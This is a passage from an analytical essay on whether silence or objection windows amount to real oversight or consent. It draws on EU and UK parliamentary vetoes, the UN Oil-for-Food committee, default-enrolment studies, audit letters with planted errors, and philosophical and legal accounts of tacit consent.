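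Political scientists have long disagreed about how well such arrangements work. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe one camp that assumes officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, and so equates delegation with abdication. Another camp sees how much oversight legislatures carry out and assumes that it is enough. A low number of objections is consistent with both views, so counting objections can't settle the disagreement.

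### Votes and volunteers

Close votes show how hard it is to assemble enough objectors. In one sitting in May 2009, the European Parliament considered two measures that would have introduced the same new energy label, one for televisions and one for fridges. An objection needed 393 votes. Kaeding and Hardacre report that the objection to the television label passed with 399, while the objection to the fridge label failed with 389. Parliament had sided with a consumer organisation on televisions and with the manufacturers on fridges. The label's merits are unlikely to explain the different results. A year later Parliament blocked the use of thrombin, an enzyme used to glue pieces of meat together, with 370 votes, one more than it needed.

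Close results like these help explain why members might not object. Kaeding and Hardacre suggest that some hesitate even when they agree with the criticism, because Parliament can only reject a measure as a whole and they don't want to be blamed for blocking it over one flaw.

At NATO and in other bodies where a single objection is enough to block approval, each member may leave the unpleasant job of objecting to another. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in 1985 as the *volunteer's dilemma*.

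Suppose a bad proposal is before *n* members. Each member gains *b* if it is stopped, and a member who objects loses *c*, which is less than *b*. A member who knew that everyone else would stay silent would object. But she would prefer someone else to do it, since she would then gain *b* without losing *c*.

If all the members behave alike and can't coordinate, each stays silent with some probability *q*. In equilibrium *q* must make objecting and staying silent equally attractive, or everyone would do the same thing. Objecting yields *b* − *c* for certain. Staying silent yields *b* unless the other *n* − 1 members stay silent too, so it is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)) on average. Setting the two equal gives

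*q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*,

and the chance that nobody at all objects is

*q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

If the cost of objecting is a fifth of the benefit (*c*/*b* = 0.2), a lone member would always object. With two members, each objects 80 per cent of the time, and the bad proposal gets through in 4 per cent of cases. With 32 members, as in NATO, each objects only about 5 per cent of the time, and the proposal gets through in about 19 per cent of cases. Adding members who are entitled to object therefore makes the group less likely to stop a proposal that all of them dislike.

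However large the group, though, the chance that nobody objects never exceeds *c*/*b*, here 20 per cent. For the model to produce a catch rate as low as 10 per cent with 32 members, the burden of objecting would have to be about 90 per cent of the benefit of stopping the proposal. That may sometimes be true at NATO, where an ally that breaks silence risks isolation, but it seems unlikely for a routine matter on which an objection means one short letter. Free-riding can therefore explain some missed objections, but if the catch rate is very low, some members have probably also failed to notice the problem. The model excludes that possibility because it assumes that everyone recognises a bad proposal.

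The model also leaves out communication between potential objectors. Ambassadors who see each other every week can agree on who will write the letter, or write it together, as France, Germany and Belgium did in 2003.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A researcher could estimate the catch rate by asking independent experts to review a random sample of passed proposals and say how many should have failed. She could detect anticipation by comparing early drafts with the submitted texts, or by checking whether proposals change when the people entitled to object change, even if nobody objects before or after. Inattention should show up in meeting records or in logs of who opened a document. If objections are rare because of the number of votes required, they should become more common when the threshold falls.

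Researchers have tried some of this on the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency. It became much more active in the 1970s, and Congress began reining it in in 1979. A 1982 article on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research institute, raised the possibility that congressional influence over agencies had been "substantial and regular" all along, rather than Congress belatedly noticing an agency out of control. On this account, the agency had been doing what the Senate subcommittee in charge of it wanted, and the subcommittee's preferences then changed because nearly all its members were replaced in 1977. The first statistical tests of the idea had serious problems and had to be redone. Still, this is the right kind of evidence, since it concerns what an agency does when its overseers' preferences change.

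The EU evidence consists mostly of individual cases. Kaeding and Hardacre describe two in which a European Parliament committee drafted an objection but withdrew it before voting. The environment committee drafted one to a measure on animal testing, and the transport committee drafted one to a measure on "loop belts", which hold a small child on an adult's lap in an aircraft. Safety tests in the 1990s had suggested that these belts could injure children, and members suspected that the rules had not changed because airlines did not want to pay for extra seats. Both committees withdrew their objections after the Commission wrote to say that it would take Parliament's demands into account when it next revised the measure.

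Neither case appears in a list of vetoes, but Parliament got a promise in both. Kaeding and Hardacre warn that the Commission may not keep such promises, and that everyone may forget them if the next revision is years away and new people have taken over. The Commission had also lobbied hard for its measures, sometimes harder than Kaeding and Hardacre expected. So when a committee withdraws an objection, either the Commission or the committee may have given way.

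In a third case the Commission withdrew its draft. In 2008 it proposed new rules on aviation security, a small part of which concerned body scanners at airports. The transport committee, which was responsible for the file, did not intend to object. Members of the civil liberties committee then heard about the scanners and took a critical resolution to the full Parliament, which passed it by 361 votes to 16, with 181 abstentions. The resolution was not legally binding, but it drew so much press coverage and so many reactions from national politicians that the commissioner gave up the draft.

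By the summer of 2010, Parliament had formally blocked three measures under the older procedure and won concessions on three others, so a count of vetoes misses half of the known cases in which Parliament had an effect. This supports Kaeding and Stack's claim about bargaining. But all three concessions came after members had objected or complained publicly, so they show the Commission responding to opposition rather than foreseeing it. If officials drop an idea because they expect opposition, there may be no draft to find.

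The scanner case is also evidence of inattention. The committee responsible for checking the draft had let it through, and other members caught it late, more or less by luck. Kaeding and Hardacre conclude that opposition under the older procedure tended to arise "more by accident than by design". Parliament's 20 committees each told members about new measures in their own way. Some sent a newsletter with comments, while others just forwarded the drafts by email. In many committees, one coordinator from each political group decided whether a draft deserved a closer look.

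The committee on economic affairs has since become more systematic. According to Kaeding, about once a month it publicly discusses one or two delegated acts the coordinators have picked. It also tries to step in earlier. EU agencies draft many of the financial rules after public consultations, and the Commission must go back to the agency to change the substance of a draft. At that point, members who have heard from banks, insurers or other interested groups can press for changes, with a veto still available.

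The Commission submitted 422 delegated acts between 2014 and 2016, and about 31 per cent of all delegated acts up to 2017 concerned monetary affairs. If that share held in those three years, the committee received roughly 44 acts a year and could discuss between 12 and 24 of them. Inattention is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of vetoes in this committee, though other committees may differ. Nobody has published a review of a random sample of the delegated acts that passed, so Parliament's catch rate remains unknown.

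### The UN's Oil-for-Food contracts

The objection window in the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme is unusual because it was thoroughly inspected afterwards and because members objected often. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council banned most trade with Iraq. From 1996 to 2003, the programme let Iraq sell oil and spend the proceeds on food, medicine and other civilian goods. Iraq chose its own suppliers and negotiated its own contracts. At first, every contract for goods went to the 661 Committee, which was made up of the Security Council's members. The committee approved a contract unless any member placed a hold on it or blocked it by a set date.

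The UN's Independent Inquiry Committee, led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, later examined how this worked. *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) cites officials' estimates that the United States placed about 90 per cent of the holds and Britain about 10 per cent. Other members occasionally placed one, but many, including the Netherlands, Norway and Syria, never did.

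Most committee members left the checking of contracts to the United States and Britain. This comes close to another solution of the volunteer's dilemma, in which one member always objects and the others rely on it. The United States sent every application to Washington, where about 60 people from several departments and intelligence agencies reviewed them. Britain's customs service, export control office and defence ministry also reviewed them. Germany and Japan checked contracts closely too when they were on the committee. Jean-David Levitte, a former French ambassador to the UN, said that only the American and British governments received the complete contracts, because only they had asked for them.

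The United States and Britain were mainly looking for "dual-use" goods, civilian items that Iraq could also use to make weapons. The United States defined dual use more broadly than others did. It also placed holds because it suspected that a supplier was a front company for the Iraqi government, or because it needed more time to read long documents. British holds mostly concerned weapons of mass destruction or the way a contract was structured.

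Meanwhile Iraq was demanding kickbacks. Suppliers would charge the programme more than their goods were worth and pass some of the difference back to the regime, outside the UN-controlled account. GAO's *United Nations* (2006) estimates that Iraq collected between $1.5 billion and $3.5 billion this way. An earlier GAO estimate, presented to the Senate in Christoff's *United Nations* (2004), was $4.4 billion for 1997 to 2002, but that figure also included illegal surcharges on oil.

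Some holds did concern prices or kickbacks. A British official told the inquiry that Britain often placed a hold when a price looked too high or a contract appeared to include a commission for "after-sales service". In November 1999 an American diplomat, Peter Burleigh, told journalists that the United States had held contracts with companies that paid percentages to Iraqi officials. But he gave no details, and a colleague later told the inquiry that he had none. GAO found that few contracts were held over price alone.

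The UN office that ran the programme was supposed to check prices before contracts reached the committee. It had no clear authority to reject a contract over its price, and it didn't hire customs experts who could check prices thoroughly. When it did mention a price to the committee, it usually said only that the price seemed high. One of its officials told GAO that about 70 of some 30,000 contracts in its database had specific problems with price or value. The office itself approved more than half of those 70 under powers that the Security Council had given it in 1999 and 2002.

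We can roughly estimate how many contracts should have been flagged for kickbacks. A newspaper reported in 1997 that Iraqi agents were asking for up to 10 per cent, and in 1999 a Japanese company told its government that Iraq wanted 10 per cent. If few suppliers paid more than that, even GAO's lower estimate implies kickbacks on contracts worth about $15 billion. Iraq received about $31 billion of goods under the programme, so kickbacks probably affected at least about half of the contracts by value, and the catch rate must have been close to zero.

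The result was very different for weapons. GAO credits the committee, especially its American and British reviewers, with keeping dual-use goods out of Iraq. According to the United Nations, Volcker's report also found that the programme had helped prevent Iraq from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The same people, reviewing the same contracts under the same rule, stopped what they were looking for. No one could have learned anything about the kickbacks from the total number of holds, however large.

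Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to complain, failed as well. Companies that had agreed to pay kickbacks would not report themselves, and the Iraqis who lost out had no say in the committee. Some suppliers did complain about Iraq's demands to the UN office. In December 2000 one of the office's directors recommended telling the committee, and the committee's British member asked for a written report, but the inquiry found no evidence that the committee ever received one. The inquiry also found no sign that the committee discussed kickbacks on goods between 1997 and 1999, although newspapers had written about them.

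Other members complained about the holds. France thought they damaged the programme and encouraged smuggling. One Dutch official suspected that the United States was using them to bring about regime change. A Portuguese official found them restrictive but not malicious, and thought they arose because only the Americans and the British had the staff to screen contracts. Outsiders can't easily tell who was right, because nobody knows how many of the held contracts were harmless.

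The Security Council responded by sending fewer contracts to the committee for approval. In late 1999, partly to reduce the number of holds, it allowed the UN office to approve food, medicine and other listed goods without the committee. In 2002 it limited the committee's review to contracts with goods from a list of items that might have military uses, and let the office approve the rest. Many contracts came off hold as a result. The change made sense if weapons were the only worry, but it also meant that the two governments that were reading the contracts no longer reviewed most of them.

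The committee handled Iraq's oil sales differently. It approved oil prices by consensus, so no price took effect until every member accepted it. Iraq had been getting the committee to approve prices below the market rate and then charging buyers an illegal surcharge. According to a statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the consensus rule slowed the response because countries that profited from these deals could refuse to support reforms. But the rule also allowed the United States and Britain to refuse. From October 2001 they withheld their agreement on a price until the oil had been delivered, so buyers had no guaranteed bargain from which to pay a surcharge. GAO concluded that this curbed the surcharges. The two governments could block an oil price just by not agreeing to it, whereas to block a bad goods contract they had to find it before a deadline.

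## Does requiring an explicit yes lead to more refusals?

When a proposal needs an explicit yes, a party can block it just by not agreeing, as the United States and Britain could with an Iraqi oil price. The European Parliament's recent record doesn't suggest that this rule leads to more refusals than approval by silence. The Parliament works under both rules, and between July 2019 and July 2024 it voted on whether to consent to 120 international agreements and refused none of them, according to its activity report.

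An agreement fails unless it wins a majority of the votes cast, so refusing one takes fewer votes than blocking a delegated act. Yet Parliament refused none of the 120 agreements, while it has blocked about 0.9 per cent of delegated acts since 2009. That difference could easily be chance, since a parliament that refused 0.9 per cent of agreements would approve 120 in a row about one time in three. But if it refused one agreement in 20, the chance of 120 approvals in a row would be only about one in 500. The need for an explicit yes can't have led to many refusals in those years.

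Parliament had refused before. In February 2010 it voted 378 to 196 to reject an agreement that gave American counter-terrorism investigators access to data on European bank transfers. Members thought it did too little to protect privacy, and they accepted a revised version that July. In July 2012 Parliament rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions, and nobody negotiated a second version. The vote followed street protests by people who feared that ACTA would lead to policing of the internet.

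The activity report suggests that later agreements fared better partly because Parliament and the Commission cooperated more. Parliament can pass resolutions during negotiations. In the talks on the EU's trade agreement with the UK, it publicly set out its requirements, and a group of its members followed progress almost weekly. If negotiators adapt to such demands, the lack of refusals is partly due to their anticipating Parliament's objections, and the same may be true of delegated acts.

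A less flattering explanation is that Parliament often votes too late. The EU began applying 32 of the 120 agreements, in full or in part, before Parliament voted. It began applying the UK trade agreement on 1 January 2021, a week after negotiators finished it. Parliament consented almost four months later, by 660 votes to 5 with 32 abstentions, as EUbusiness reported. A refusal at that point would have disrupted trade that already depended on the agreement. According to the activity report, early application "effectively eroded" Parliament's powers.

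A deal can still be refused after it takes effect. The EU was already applying the bank data agreement when Parliament rejected it. But requiring an explicit yes offers much less protection if the deal takes effect before anyone has said yes.

### Statutory instruments in the UK

British ministers make many detailed rules as statutory instruments, under powers that Acts of Parliament give them. When Parliament passes such an Act, it also decides how it will check the instruments. Under the negative procedure, an instrument stands unless either House votes to annul it, usually within 40 days. Under the affirmative procedure, ministers normally submit a draft, which becomes law only if both Houses approve it. (Instruments on taxation need only the approval of the House of Commons.)

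Most instruments go through the negative procedure. In the parliamentary session of 1983–84 there were 947 negative instruments and 180 affirmative ones, according to a written answer in Hansard, Parliament's official record (*HC Deb 20 May 1985 vol 79 c313W*). Over the ten sessions up to then, negative instruments outnumbered affirmative ones by more than five to one.

Parliament almost never rejects either kind of instrument. Igor Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, said in 2016 that the two Houses had rejected only 17 of the 170,000 instruments made since 1950, according to Hodder Education's *The dangers of delegated legislation*. The House of Lords rejected six of these, which leaves 11 for the Commons.

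The Hansard Society's *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process* counts six negative instruments that MPs have rejected: four in 1951, one in 1953 and one in 1979. The Lords annulled another, on the rules for London's new elections, in February 2000, according to Hansard's *HL Deb 06 March 2002 vol 632 cc23-5WA* (2002). Besides these seven rejections, the other ten appear to have involved affirmative instruments, such as a 1968 order on sanctions against Southern Rhodesia.

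If negative instruments outnumbered affirmative ones by the same margin throughout, Parliament has rejected affirmative instruments at about eight times the rate of negative ones. This estimate rests on only 17 cases, and Parliament tends to require approval for the more important powers, which are more likely to cause disputes. Not every rejection was a defeat for the government, which in 1969 asked its own MPs to vote down its orders on new constituency boundaries. If the average for those ten sessions held throughout, Parliament has considered more than 9,000 affirmative instruments since 1950 and approved about 999 in every 1,000.

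The two procedures differ more clearly in what gets debated. Every affirmative instrument needs a decision, while a negative one is debated only if someone requests a debate and gets time for it. UK Parliament's *Negative procedure*, a guide for members, warns that a backbencher's motion is unlikely to be debated. Debates can also come too late. The Hansard Society describes three at the end of one session that all took place after the 40 days had run out. By then, members can only ask for the instrument to be revoked, and the legal effect of such a vote is untested.

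Debates on negative instruments are rare, but they last longer than debates on affirmative ones. The Hansard Society's *Living on a prayer (motion)* puts the median in the Commons at 70 minutes, against 20 for affirmative instruments. In the Lords it was 76 minutes against 46. MPs dealt with affirmative instruments in ten minutes or less on 37 occasions, whereas their shortest debate on a negative one took about 25 minutes. The Hansard Society suggests that members scrutinise an instrument more seriously when they have chosen to debate it. Under the negative procedure, then, a few instruments get longer debates instead of every instrument getting a short one.

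The UK uses an objection window for treaties. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must normally put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If only the Lords vote against ratification, the government can go ahead after explaining why. If the Commons vote against it, that explanation starts another 21 sitting days, in which MPs can object again. In theory MPs can delay a treaty indefinitely this way, but they never did so in the Act's first 15 years. The government controls most of the Commons timetable and need not schedule a vote, so MPs may get no chance to object before the window closes.

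The Lords objected in January 2024, voting by 214 to 171 that the government should not ratify its asylum treaty with Rwanda until it had put promised safeguards in place. The government ratified the treaty that April, after Parliament had passed the accompanying Act. Also in 2024, the Commons committee on constitutional affairs recommended that MPs should be able to debate and vote on the most important treaties before ratification. Judging by the record on statutory instruments, that change would probably produce more debates than refusals.

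### Pensions and organ donation

A proposal that needs explicit approval from a parliament rarely fails because nobody responds, since a government or committee that wants it makes sure the vote takes place. Individuals often have nobody to make sure they respond.

In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that changed its pension plan in 1998. Before the change, employees had to ask to join. The company automatically enrolled those hired from April 1998 unless they opted out, and put 3 per cent of their pay into a low-risk fund. Among employees who had been with the company for three to 15 months, 37 per cent were members under the old rule and 86 per cent under the new one.

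The share of employees who stayed out of the plan was 63 per cent when they had to sign up, but only 14 per cent when they were enrolled automatically and had to opt out. Most of those who didn't join under the old rule can't have firmly objected to the plan. The new rule had a drawback, because many automatic members kept the contribution rate and fund the company had picked, a combination hardly anyone had chosen before.

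Later research has lowered the estimated benefit. *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), by James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues, estimates that automatic enrolment raises saving by only about 0.6 per cent of income in the long run. Many employees who don't join at once join later, and many automatically enrolled employees withdraw their savings when they change jobs.

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein tested the same idea on organ donation in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003). They asked 161 people online to imagine they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be donors. Forty-two per cent became donors when they had to opt in, compared with 82 per cent when they were donors unless they opted out. When there was no default and they had to choose, 79 per cent said yes.

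People who had to choose refused about as often (21 per cent) as people who had to opt out (18 per cent). Only when doing nothing counted as a no did the share of non-donors rise to 58 per cent. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Gabriel Carroll and colleagues report a similar pattern at a company that required new employees to state whether they wanted to join its pension plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to ask to join. Requiring an answer is different from treating silence as a refusal, although both rules require an explicit yes.

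Johnson and Goldstein also compared countries. About 12 per cent of Germans had agreed to donate under an opt-in rule, while 99.98 per cent of Austrians counted as donors under an opt-out rule. The Austrian figure means only that hardly anyone had objected. Actual donations differed far less, and Johnson and Goldstein estimated they were about 16 per cent higher in opt-out countries after allowing for other differences.

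Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults, covering 73,675 people, in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019). On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no choice, that is roughly the difference between 50 and 77 per cent of people ending up with the option. Results varied widely. Several studies found no significant effect, and in two, people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default.

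The average is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. In 2022 Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected for this in a larger collection of studies of defaults, reminders, labels and other "nudges", and the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. Defaults may still have an effect, since the collection mixed very different methods and the effects varied a great deal. Publication bias is also unlikely to explain the pension result, because it comes from one company's records on thousands of employees.

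### Audit letters with planted errors

These studies can't show whether an explicit yes helps people catch mistakes, because researchers can't mark a decision to join a pension plan as right or wrong. A bill is easier to check, and auditors often write to a company's customers to ask whether the balance in the company's books is correct. Some letters ask for a reply either way. Others ask for a reply only if the balance is wrong, which makes them a kind of objection window. Several researchers have deliberately put errors into such letters and counted how many customers noticed.

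The clearest test is Yeary's *An Empirical Study of Nonsampling Errors in the Confirmation of Accounts Receivable* (1975). In 1974 he wrote to customers of a men's clothing store in Stillwater, Oklahoma, where the average balance was about $73. A local accounting firm let him use its name so that the letters would look like part of a real audit. Yeary raised or lowered the balance by 5 or 20 per cent in 272 of the letters. Half of these asked customers to reply whether or not the balance was right, and half asked them to reply only if it was wrong.

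| What the customer did | Reply either way (136 letters) | Reply only if wrong (136 letters) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the error | 63 (46%) | 26 (19%) |
| Confirmed the wrong balance | 42 (31%) | 1 (1%) |
| Did not reply | 31 (23%) | 109 (80%) |

Asking customers to reply either way more than doubled the share of errors caught, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Only those letters came with a stamped return envelope, and only those customers got a reminder if they didn't answer. If we count only replies to the first letter, the difference shrinks to 50 errors caught against 26.

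The reminders brought in 35 more replies, but only 13 of them reported an error, while the other 22 were signatures confirming a wrong balance. Of the 70 customers who answered the first letter, 20 confirmed a wrong balance. Yeary counted any reply that arrived more than three days after the reminder went out as a reply to it. Some customers seem to have signed to get rid of the request, much as users of AI agents may click through approval prompts.

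Customers reported errors in their own favour almost as often as errors that would have cost them money, so self-interest doesn't explain the errors they missed. They were somewhat better at spotting large errors than small ones when asked to reply whether or not anything was wrong, but hardly any better when asked to reply only if something was wrong.

When a letter goes unanswered, auditors look for other evidence, such as later payments, rather than treating the silence as a rejection. If they counted silence as a rejection, as affirmative consent does, the 31 unanswered letters would be added to the 63 reported errors, and the catch rate would rise to 69 per cent. But some correct balances would be rejected too. Yeary sent 70 other customers a correct balance and asked them to reply either way, and 13 never answered.

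With these figures and one bill in ten wrong, treating silence as a no would be better than treating it as a yes when a wrong bill did more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a correct one did good. In the invented example of 100 deals at the start, where the principal looked at only half of them, that threshold was nine times. It is lower for the real customers because most of them answered when asked, so fewer correct bills failed.

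Three earlier experiments showed smaller differences in the same direction. Gordon Davis, John Neter and Roger Palmer (1967) changed a code number on statements from a bank in Minnesota. Thomas Hubbard and Jerry Bullington (1972) changed the balances of a fuel distributor's customers, most of them households. Warren (1973), in *Selection Among Alternative Confirmation Forms*, changed loan and savings balances at a university credit union in Michigan.

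| Experiment | Errors caught, reply either way | Errors caught, reply only if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Davis, Neter and Palmer | 59% | 44% |
| Hubbard and Bullington, balance too high | 51% | 44% |
| Hubbard and Bullington, balance too low | 46% | 35% |
| Warren | 29% of replies | 17% of letters |
| Yeary | 46% | 19% |

Hubbard and Bullington's difference was not statistically significant. Davis and his colleagues attributed theirs mainly to reminders. Warren's 29 per cent counts only the customers who replied. About three quarters did, so the rate for all letters was probably nearer 21 per cent, only a little above 17. He also excluded 51 people who had asked the credit union for their balance and were presumably among the more careful.

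The experiments are half a century old and concern small sums, so the exact rates may not carry over to other settings. But in all of them, people caught more errors when asked to reply either way than when asked to reply only if they objected. Even then, they caught no more than 59 per cent of the errors in any experiment.

In *Accounts Receivable Confirmation Usage And Effectiveness*, Armitage surveyed practising auditors, whose estimates of detection rates were 20 to 40 percentage points above the experimental results for both kinds of letter.

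Regulators have since banned or restricted letters that ask for a reply only if something is wrong. Britain's audit regulator, the FRC (2023), prohibited them, although they were already rare there, according to ICAEW's *Updating and enhancing external audit confirmations*. Ireland has also prohibited them. Under the American standard, PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), they aren't sufficient evidence on their own, but auditors may still use them alongside other checks, for example when there are many small, similar accounts and good reason to expect few errors.

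A third kind of letter leaves the balance blank and asks the customer to fill it in, which makes it harder to sign without looking. The PCAOB considers the answers potentially more reliable but warns that fewer people may reply. Of the 70 customers in Yeary's study who received a blank form, 38 gave the right balance, eight gave a wrong one and 23 didn't reply.

### Refusals, errors caught and decisions on record

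A rule that produces more refusals doesn't necessarily catch more errors. In Stillwater, among customers asked to reply whether or not the balance was right, 23 per cent failed to answer when it was wrong and 19 per cent when it was right, so silence was almost no guide to whether a bill was correct. Treating silence as a refusal would have stopped more wrong bills mainly by stopping more bills of every kind. The improvement from checking was the rise in reported errors from 19 to 46 per cent, and reminders and envelopes account for some of that rise.

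Whether anyone has taken responsibility for a decision is a separate question from whether errors were caught. When both Houses approve a statutory instrument after ten minutes of debate, they may have examined it no better than one they let through in silence, but their approval is on record and voters can hold them to it. When 40 days pass without an objection, nobody can tell from the record whether any member read the instrument.

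The audit letters show how misleading such a record can be. Of the customers who received a wrong balance, 105 replied in writing when asked to reply either way, compared with 27 when asked to reply only if it was wrong. But 42 of those 105 replies confirmed the false balance, which would have given an auditor 42 signed assurances that looked like evidence of checking. *A Summary of Research and Enforcement Release Evidence on Confirmation Use* (Caster, Elder and Janvrin, 2008) points to American enforcement cases that involved forged confirmations, so in some cases the customer may not have signed at all.

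## When does silence count as consent?

A bank customer can lose money by staying silent without having agreed to anything. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have adopted with variations, a customer who takes more than a year to report a forged cheque generally can't make the bank refund it, even if he never opened the statement that listed it. The rule lets banks treat old payments as final and puts the loss on the person best placed to recognise a false signature.

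Conversely, someone may like a proposal, say nothing, and still be free to back out. Whether silence binds a person is therefore a separate question from whether it shows that he agreed. The first depends on the rules that apply to him, and the second on what he knew and chose.

### Locke's traveller and Hume's passenger

John Locke held in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that only a person's own consent can subject him to a government. Few people have ever expressly promised to obey one, so he argued that the rest consent tacitly, simply by owning land in a country, lodging there for a week or "barely travelling freely on the highway".

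Locke held that tacit consent binds a person only while he uses the land or the road, so a landowner who sells his land may join another state. Tacit consent also doesn't make him a member of the society. That takes an express promise, which normally binds him for good.

David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that staying in a country implies consent only if a person thinks he has a choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages can't simply leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by leaping into the ocean. Staying on board doesn't show that the man accepts the captain's authority.

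Hume called consent the best foundation a government can have, but thought it so rare that there must be another. In his view, people could therefore owe their government obedience without having consented to it. Similarly, a passenger may have good reason to obey the captain in a storm without having agreed to the voyage. For Hume, the truest tacit consent comes from a foreigner who learns about a country's government and laws before settling there.

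### Simmons's board meeting

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons set out the conditions silence must meet to count as real consent. By consent he means intentionally and voluntarily giving someone else a right to act where normally only you may decide, and taking on a duty not to interfere. This need not involve words.

In his example, a chairman ends a board meeting by announcing that the next one will take place on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of the usual Thursday, and that attendance is mandatory. "Any objections?" he asks, and nobody speaks. Simmons thinks the members have consented as fully as if they had shouted "aye", provided that five conditions hold:

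1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. There is a definite and reasonable period for objections, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person can tell when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

Conditions 1 to 3 rule out silence from people who are confused about what is happening, how to object or how long they have to do so. Requiring members to do a perfect back handspring to object would break condition 4. Condition 5 would be broken if the chairman were also the local magistrate and jailed anyone who objected, but not if members were just nervous of him or afraid of losing a lift to the station.

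Silence proves little when people may not have looked. In the Stillwater audit experiment, 80 per cent of customers with a wrong balance said nothing when asked to reply only if they saw an error. At that rate, if one bill in ten is wrong and every customer with a correct bill stays silent, silence raises an auditor's confidence that a bill is correct only from 90 per cent to about 92.

Even when all five conditions hold, silence doesn't show that a person likes the proposal. Simmons separates consent as an act from consent as an attitude of approval. A board member who hates Tuesdays but knowingly lets the change through has consented to it. The Greek government seems to have done the same at NATO in 1999, when it let the air campaign against Yugoslavia go ahead despite overwhelming opposition at home.

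By this standard Locke's traveller has not consented, because nobody has offered him a choice. Simmons thinks Locke confused signs of consent with acts that merely "imply consent". Such an act may suggest that someone would have consented if asked, make no sense unless he was ready to consent, or bind him as if he had consented. For example, someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions because it would be unfair to play and ignore them, even if he never agreed to accept them. The traveller may owe the government something for similar reasons.

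Plato's *Crito* contains a better case for consent by residence than Locke's. In it, the personified laws of Athens say that every Athenian who comes of age may inspect the city's institutions and, if he dislikes them, leave with his property. Simmons finds this version much more plausible because it offers a real choice. Hume's peasant would still object that leaving is too hard for him.

### The board member who wasn't listening

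Simmons calls it a "patent absurdity" to suppose that someone can give binding consent unintentionally. Terence Rajivan Edward disagrees in *Unintentional Consent*. He imagines a board member daydreaming when the chairman asks for objections. Colleagues could quite naturally tell him afterwards that he consented by not objecting and now has to attend.

Edward proposes that a person consents if he is responsible for giving the sign of consent, whether or not he meant to give it. The daydreamer's silence counts because he could have paid attention. A man who had fainted could not have, so his silence presumably would not count. Edward adds that people can agree in advance that their silence will count as consent. If the daydreamer joined the board under such a rule, his silence counts because of that earlier choice.

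The example is convincing evidence that the daydreamer may have to attend on Tuesday, but weaker evidence that he agreed to the change, since he had never heard of it. He may have a duty to attend because he accepted the rule when he joined, or because his colleagues made arrangements when he didn't object. In either case, the chairman could fairly expect him at the meeting but could not cite him as a supporter of the change.

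*Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis, 2017) offers another reading of Locke, in which tacit consent is a reasonable presumption that someone really has consented, and evidence can overturn it. In the boardroom, the chairman could then assume that everyone agreed until the daydreamer proved that he hadn't been listening. On Edward's view, that proof would not help the daydreamer, because he should have listened.

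### Silence in contract law

In January 1861 Paul Felthouse, a London builder, was haggling with his nephew John over a horse. He offered £30 15s, halfway between their prices, and wrote that he would consider the horse his if he heard no more about it. John didn't answer, but he told William Bindley, who was auctioning John's farm stock, that the horse was already sold. Bindley sold it by mistake.

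The uncle sued Bindley and lost. In *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), the court accepted that John had meant his uncle to have the horse at that price. But it found no contract, because John had not told his uncle so, and the uncle had no right to make John write a letter to avoid a sale.

Because of this rule, people don't have to answer every offer a stranger makes. Without it, a trader could send a thousand letters ending "yours unless you object" and bill everyone who didn't reply. Similarly, under EU consumer law, a consumer who receives goods they never ordered and says nothing has not agreed to pay for them.

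However, Section 69 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, lists three exceptions, and Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Exceptions* (2016) illustrates them. In one example, a carpenter offers to mend your porch and you silently let him do it, so you owe him his usual fee. In another, a friend offers you her car for $4,000 and says she will take silence as a yes. You have bought the car if you stay silent *intending* to accept. Under this second exception, John Felthouse would probably have sold his horse.

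The remaining exception applies when people's earlier dealings make it reasonable to expect them to refuse what they don't want. In 1893 Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, held that a whip maker that had accepted several shipments of eelskins could be taken to have accepted another by keeping it for months without a word, "whatever may have been the actual state of mind of the party". Private intentions did not matter here, although they would decide the case of the friend's car.

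A seller's silence can also count as acceptance. In *Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway* (1919), a supplier's salesman took an order for meal and had weekly opportunities to tell the customer that the supplier was rejecting it. The supplier said nothing until the customer asked for delivery, and the court treated its silence as acceptance. The whip maker and the supplier had both, through their conduct, led the other side to rely on their silence.

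Under Article 18 of the UN convention on international sales of goods, silence or inactivity "does not in itself amount to acceptance", but the parties' past practice can make it count as acceptance. In 1992 a New York court held an Italian shoe manufacturer to an arbitration clause on this basis, because the manufacturer knew its business partner well and had waited months to object.

### Forty-five days and four unopened emails

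A recent American case closely resembles a veto window that nobody noticed. Thermo Fisher, a maker of scientific equipment, wanted its employees to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court. Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, reports that employees would count as having agreed unless they opted out within 45 days of hearing that the agreement was available. The company emailed one employee, Scott Rickes, about it four times at his work address. When he later sued for age discrimination, the company tried to send the case to arbitration.

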